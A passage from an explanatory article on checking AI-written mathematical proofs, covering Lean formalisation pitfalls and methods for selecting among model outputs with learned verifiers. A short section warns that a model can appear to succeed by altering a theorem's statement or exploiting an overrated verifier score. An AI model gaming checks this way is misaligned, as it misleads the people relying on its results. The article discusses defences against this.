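It isn't always short, though. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone needs over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main library. The AI company Axiom has also used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions behind that statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition wrongly left out one of the groups, for example, the list would be incomplete and the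 theorem would be false.

Several other things can go wrong after the statement is right:

- The code has to compile. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. He finished the check on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
- The proof may contain the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without a proof. Everything that depends on that step is then unproved as well.
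- The code may add its own axioms, or use a command called native_decide, which hands part of the checking to a compiler. Both increase the amount that a reader has to take on trust.
- Lean itself may have a bug. Buzzard mentions a recent one that affected soundness, the guarantee that the checker never accepts a false statement.

Some of these checks are easy to automate. A developer who writes as gasstationmanager recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using the programs SafeVerify and Comparator to confirm that the finished code proves exactly those statements. The same developer notes in *Updates* (2026) that people new to Lean may not know the risks of trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiles. Keeping the statements separate makes it harder for a model to succeed by changing the theorem, but a person still has to read them.

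Ten results that OpenAI released earlier in 2026 had already gone through more of this process. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a Lean certificate for every result. The review by noze found no "sorry", added axioms or native_decide in the ten main files. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet systematically done all the tests on the October manuscripts, but he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

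### Successes without a formal check

Learned judgement has also worked on new problems that had no real test available. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by using its own trained verifier to choose among proofs written in ordinary language. OpenAI reported that a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 points out of 42 at the same competition. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a summary of an interview with the researchers, attributes OpenAI's result to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify rather than to formal proof tools.

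These results contradict any version of Chollet's argument in which a system without real tests must fail on problems it hasn't seen. But olympiad problems are only partly unfamiliar. Each one is new, but the mathematics is elementary, the proofs are short, and decades of earlier competitions provide similar examples. Learned judges have done worse on research papers, where the two methods that Barkallah and colleagues tested missed many known errors. The OpenAI result is also weaker evidence than DeepSeek's, because the published account doesn't establish what part a learned verifier played.

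People also make mistakes when they check proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. For a proof in words, the realistic alternative to a learned verifier is often a human reader, who takes much longer.

Real tests outside mathematics often have larger gaps than Lean does. For example, the unit tests in Stroebl and colleagues' study passed some wrong programs, which limited the gains from repeated sampling. A developer who finds such a gap can add a test to close it, and anyone can read the tests to see which inputs they cover. A learned verifier's weak points are much harder to find because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of trained weights.

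Real tests are also becoming available for more proofs. Until recently, experts needed so much time to translate a long proof into Lean that a formal check was rarely practical, and AI translations were unreliable. In May 2026, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation worked. Quanta Magazine reports that by November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours.

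This weakens Chollet's second premise for mathematics, because a model can now turn some of its reasoning in words into code that a computer can test. This translation helps much less with a medical explanation or a legal argument, because neither has an agreed formal statement to prove.

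## Ways to make selection more reliable

Best-of-N and beam search treat every score as equally reliable, although a verifier's scores are less reliable for candidates unlike its training data. Some methods address this by estimating how reliable each score is. Others combine several scores, or use a real test or a human expert to make the final decision.

### Keeping uncertain partial solutions

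A guided search fails when its value model gives low scores to the only partial solutions that lead to the right answer. To reduce these failures, Yu, Li and Wang built a value model that also estimates its own uncertainty. It has ten small scoring components on top of one language model and is trained on the same data as an ordinary OVM. Each component combines fixed random weights with weights trained to cancel them out. The cancelling works for common kinds of partial solution, so the components give similar scores, but for rare kinds their scores differ.

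Their search then uses Thompson sampling, an old method for choosing under uncertainty. It draws a random score for each partial solution from that solution's range of plausible scores, then keeps the partial solution with the highest draw. It repeats this until it has enough different partial solutions.

In the earlier cookie search, the opening "let x be each person's share" scored 0.52, and the search deleted it because three others scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Suppose the model's estimate of 0.52 has a standard deviation of 0.30, while its estimates for the other three have standard deviations of 0.05. An ordinary search that keeps two partial solutions will always delete this opening. Thompson sampling, with independent, normally distributed draws, would keep it about half the time.

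The table shows coverage on GSM8K with a Mistral-7B generator.

| Finished solutions | Plain sampling | Ordinary guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The random draws made results worse when the search finished only one solution, but improved them when it finished more. With 16 solutions, the new search roughly matched plain sampling, although it generated about eight times as much text. Yu, Li and Wang say the method was ineffective on the harder MATH problems, where the value model was already too inaccurate, and that a confident score can still be wrong.

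*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty without training a new verifier. It scores each partial solution several times with an existing PRM, switching off random parts of the PRM's network each time. On one MATH problem, a step with a calculation error scored 0.85, higher than a correct step at 0.76. But the wrong step's scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with 0.03 for the correct step.

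Their search rescores an uncertain partial solution only if it might be as good as the best of the more certain ones. Rescoring takes little time, since writing one step took about as long as 18 scorings. They report that, with equal computation and 4 to 256 candidates, the search was more accurate on MATH than best-of-N, beam search and three other searches.

Song and colleagues also prove that errors build up more slowly over a long solution if the search averages more and more scores. But the proof assumes that the scores are right on average. Distribution shift can break that assumption, because a verifier that has learned to overrate a certain mistake may do so every time.

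A different method with the same name gave worse results. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (2026) describes a search that explores more options where a separate model predicts that a PRM's scores are unreliable. The separate model worked well on new data similar to its training data. However, the search only matched ordinary beam search with instruction-tuned generators, and with reasoning models it became less accurate as computation increased. The paper attributes this to the search reaching partial solutions that are unfamiliar to both the uncertainty model and the PRM.

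### Penalising unfamiliar solutions

Keeping an uncertain partial solution makes sense during a search, because a later score can still reject it. The final choice has no later score to correct it, so a high but unreliable score is dangerous. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore lower the scores of unfamiliar candidates before choosing one:

cautious score = r − λ‖P − T‖²

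Here r is the reward model's score, λ is a constant that sets the size of the penalty, and T is the list of numbers that one of the reward model's inner layers produces for the candidate. P is a small second network's prediction of T. The second network trains on the generator's ordinary solutions, so it predicts T well for familiar solutions and badly for strange ones. This training requires no correct answers or human labels.

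Suppose λ is 0.5 and the squared prediction error is 0.1 for candidate A and 0.4 for candidate D. A's score falls from 0.74 to 0.69 and D's from 0.82 to 0.62, so the verifier now selects A, the correct candidate. But the penalty would also lower the score of a correct algebraic solution if the generator rarely used algebra. With an error of 0.6, that solution's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

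The researchers trained the second network only on GSM8K solutions, then tested it on GSM8K, on 500 MATH problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Each cell gives the highest accuracy across all sample sizes, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (plain best-of-N) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
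| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy that a wide spread of scores among wrong solutions can cause. These averages still show a small fall after the peak, although Yu, Wu and Block describe accuracy as rising steadily with more candidates. On the other two tests, the penalty limited the damage but did not make the reward model useful. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar solution worked best on both.

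A larger version of the second network predicted the reward model's numbers more accurately, but selection with it was slightly less accurate, apparently because it also predicted them well for unfamiliar solutions.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 solutions was a long, wrong one that did not end in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. The penalty could also lower the rank of a correct solution in an unusual format.

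### Letting the scores vote

A weighted vote adds up the scores of the candidates that reach each final answer. One inflated score then matters less, because it must exceed the combined scores of several other candidates.

The original four cookie attempts are too few for this to work, and D still wins. The table shows their totals and the results after two changes to the set. The scores are again invented.

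| Four attempts | Total for 6 | Total for 3 | Total for 8 | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| A second correct attempt (0.70) replaces C | 1.44 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| A third attempt that gives 3 (0.40) replaces D | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

In the second row, the scores of the two correct attempts add up to more than D's inflated score. In the third, the majority answer is wrong, but its three low scores add up to more than the correct answer's one high score. Best-of-N would have chosen the correct answer there.

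With many attempts, an answer's total is roughly

number of attempts × share of attempts that give the answer × average score

If 2% of attempts give the correct answer and 30% give the same wrong one, the correct answer wins a weighted vote only if its average score is more than 15 times as high. If correct attempts average 0.9, for example, the wrong ones must average less than 0.06. This helps explain why weighted voting gained so little from extra candidates in Brown and colleagues' experiment. Weighted voting also requires final answers that a program can match, so it can't choose among written proofs.

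### Pooling weak verifiers

A system can also combine several verifiers. If they learned from different data, one may give a low score to a wrong solution that another scores too highly. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a method that combines 33 reward models and general-purpose judges. Weaver turns each score into an accept or reject vote and gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers.

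Suppose one verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, so its rejection divides the odds that a candidate is correct by nine. Five weaker verifiers each accept 60% of correct candidates and 50% of wrong ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the strong verifier rejects a candidate and the other five accept it, an unweighted vote accepts it five to one. But if the odds started even, the candidate has only about a 22% chance of being correct.

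Weaver estimates the acceptance rates mostly without labels. If the verifiers' errors are independent, two verifiers agree more often than chance only because both verdicts depend on whether the candidate is correct. Weaver can therefore estimate the verifiers' accuracy from how often they agree, provided it also has a rough estimate of the share of candidates that are correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated that share from labels for 1% of the test questions.

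They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 100 candidates per question. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Selection method | MATH | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
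| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about 79% of the average gap between majority voting and coverage. Weighting the ten reward models equally did worse than majority voting, even though they were the highest-ranked on a public leaderboard.

Adding more verifiers brought diminishing gains because they tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions. Weaver assumes that verifiers make errors independently, so it could count their agreement on a wrong answer as evidence that they are accurate. It performed poorly on AIMO 2024, a set of hard competition problems where few candidates were correct.

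Running 33 verifiers on 100 candidates also requires computing 3,300 scores per question. To save computation, the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmarks, so its accuracy on unfamiliar questions is unknown.

### Ranking first, then running an exact check

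When an exact check exists but is slow, a learned verifier can decide which candidates to check first. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, propose this procedure:

1. Generate a batch of candidates and score them with the learned verifier.
2. Add them to a pool of unchecked candidates and rank the pool by score.
3. Run the exact check on the highest-ranked candidates and discard any that fail.
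4. Stop as soon as one passes. If none does, start again with a larger budget.

The system never returns a candidate just because it has a high score. A poor ranking makes the system waste time checking wrong candidates, but those candidates fail the checks, so it doesn't return them.

For example, suppose generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score, and half of those are correct, compared with 1% of the rest. If the system checks only high-scoring candidates, it uses 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units per candidate generated. Each candidate has a 5% chance of being both high-scoring and correct, so finding a correct one takes 40 units on average. If the scores were useless, the system would have to check every candidate, using 11 units on each. Since 5.9% of all candidates are correct, finding one would take about 186 units,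 nearly five times as much compute, but the result would pass the same check.

Dughmi and colleagues prove that their procedure has an average cost at most 154 times the lowest possible, if higher-scoring candidates are at least as likely to pass the check as lower-scoring ones. If high scores go mostly to wrong candidates, this limit no longer applies, but the exact check still rejects the wrong candidates.

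The losses in their experiments were much smaller. On competition mathematics, the scores were only a little better than chance, with a correct candidate outscoring a wrong one about 60% of the time on average. Even so, the procedure solved all 27 problems that had a correct candidate among 512. Solving them all with the same number of candidates and checks for every problem took at least 2.5 times as much computation. On programming tasks, where the scores were better, it took at least 5.1 times as much. The saving on mathematics was similar when a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the solutions.

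The researchers left out the other 33 mathematics problems, for which no candidate was correct. On such a problem the procedure would never stop, so a real system needs a spending limit. The mathematics check also relied on a published answer key. With an imperfect check, such as unit tests, the procedure can still return a wrong program.

### Limiting how much experts have to read

For a research proof in ordinary language, the final check is often a human expert. The two-stage method of Nie and colleagues filters out wrong proofs before an expert reads the rest, while limiting how many correct proofs it rejects. The number of proofs an expert has to read for each correct one is

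1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m))

where p is the share of all proofs that are correct, r is the share of wrong proofs the filter rejects, and m is the share of correct proofs it rejects by mistake. If p is 1% and m is 5%, the results on research-level problems imply about 68 proofs with repeated voting, 45 with the two-stage method, and 40 after training its second stage. These savings are smaller than those on the Putnam problems.

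Nie and colleagues also tried setting the rejection threshold in advance, using scores for 100 correct solutions to other Putnam problems, instead of choosing it with the test answers. With a target of rejecting at most 5% of correct proofs, the two-stage method rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and 2 of 50 correct ones. Voting rejected no proofs, because at least two of the 100 correct solutions had received 16 out of 16 votes for rejection, so no threshold could meet the target and still reject anything.

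This works only if the new proofs resemble those used to set the threshold. The statistical rule also requires at least 45 known correct solutions for a 5% target, which may be hard to find in a new area of research.

Training the second stage on competition problems slightly raised the share of wrong research proofs rejected, from 58.0% to 62.3%. With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after the corrections. Experts also make errors. When Nie and colleagues rechecked Hard2Verify, they changed the labels of five of the 42 solutions that mathematicians had marked as correct.

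### Retraining on the generator's own solutions

If a verifier misjudges a generator's solutions because they look unfamiliar, the direct fix is to label some of them and retrain the verifier on them. Snell and colleagues did something similar when they switched to a PRM trained on PaLM 2's own rollouts. On 50 MATH problems, Song and colleagues found that PRM scores varied more between repeated scorings when the solutions came from a less familiar generator, a further sign of a mismatch. They did not test whether retraining would fix the mismatch.

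Retraining the verifier on solutions like D may teach it to reject division by 12, but the gap can reopen because best-of-N will then pick whichever other mistake the verifier overrates most. Training the generator on the verifier's scores makes such mistakes more common.

A value model can go out of date even if the solutions look the same, because the right score depends on which generator finishes the solution. If the old generator succeeded 75% of the time from a given opening and a better one succeeds 95% of the time, the old score is now too low.

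The verifier needs new labels as the generator changes, and DeepSeekMath-V2's training provided them. Labels are easy to get when a program can check final answers, but much harder for proofs.

### Matching the repairs to the kinds of shift

In the table, an empty cell means that none of these experiments tested that combination.

| Repair | Unfamiliar problems | Unfamiliar solutions | Candidates favoured by selection |
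|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware search | | More accurate when a Qwen PRM scored a Llama model's solutions (Song and colleagues) | Better coverage on GSM8K (Yu, Li and Wang), but larger searches did worse with reasoning models (*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling*) |
| Caution | Smaller declines on MATH and BIG-Bench Hard after training on GSM8K | | 81.1% on GSM8K with 512 candidates, against 71.5% without it |
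| Weighted voting | | | Much more accurate than taking the highest score in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' search |
| Weaver | | | Kept improving with more candidates after majority voting had levelled off |
| Ranking before an exact check | | Solved every solvable problem with a reasoning model's solutions | The exact check rejects wrong candidates with high scores |
| One-sided verification | Training on competition problems helped slightly on research proofs | | |
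| Retraining the verifier | | Snell and colleagues switched to a PRM trained on their own generator's solutions | Labels on high-scoring wrong solutions were especially useful in Lightman and colleagues' experiment |
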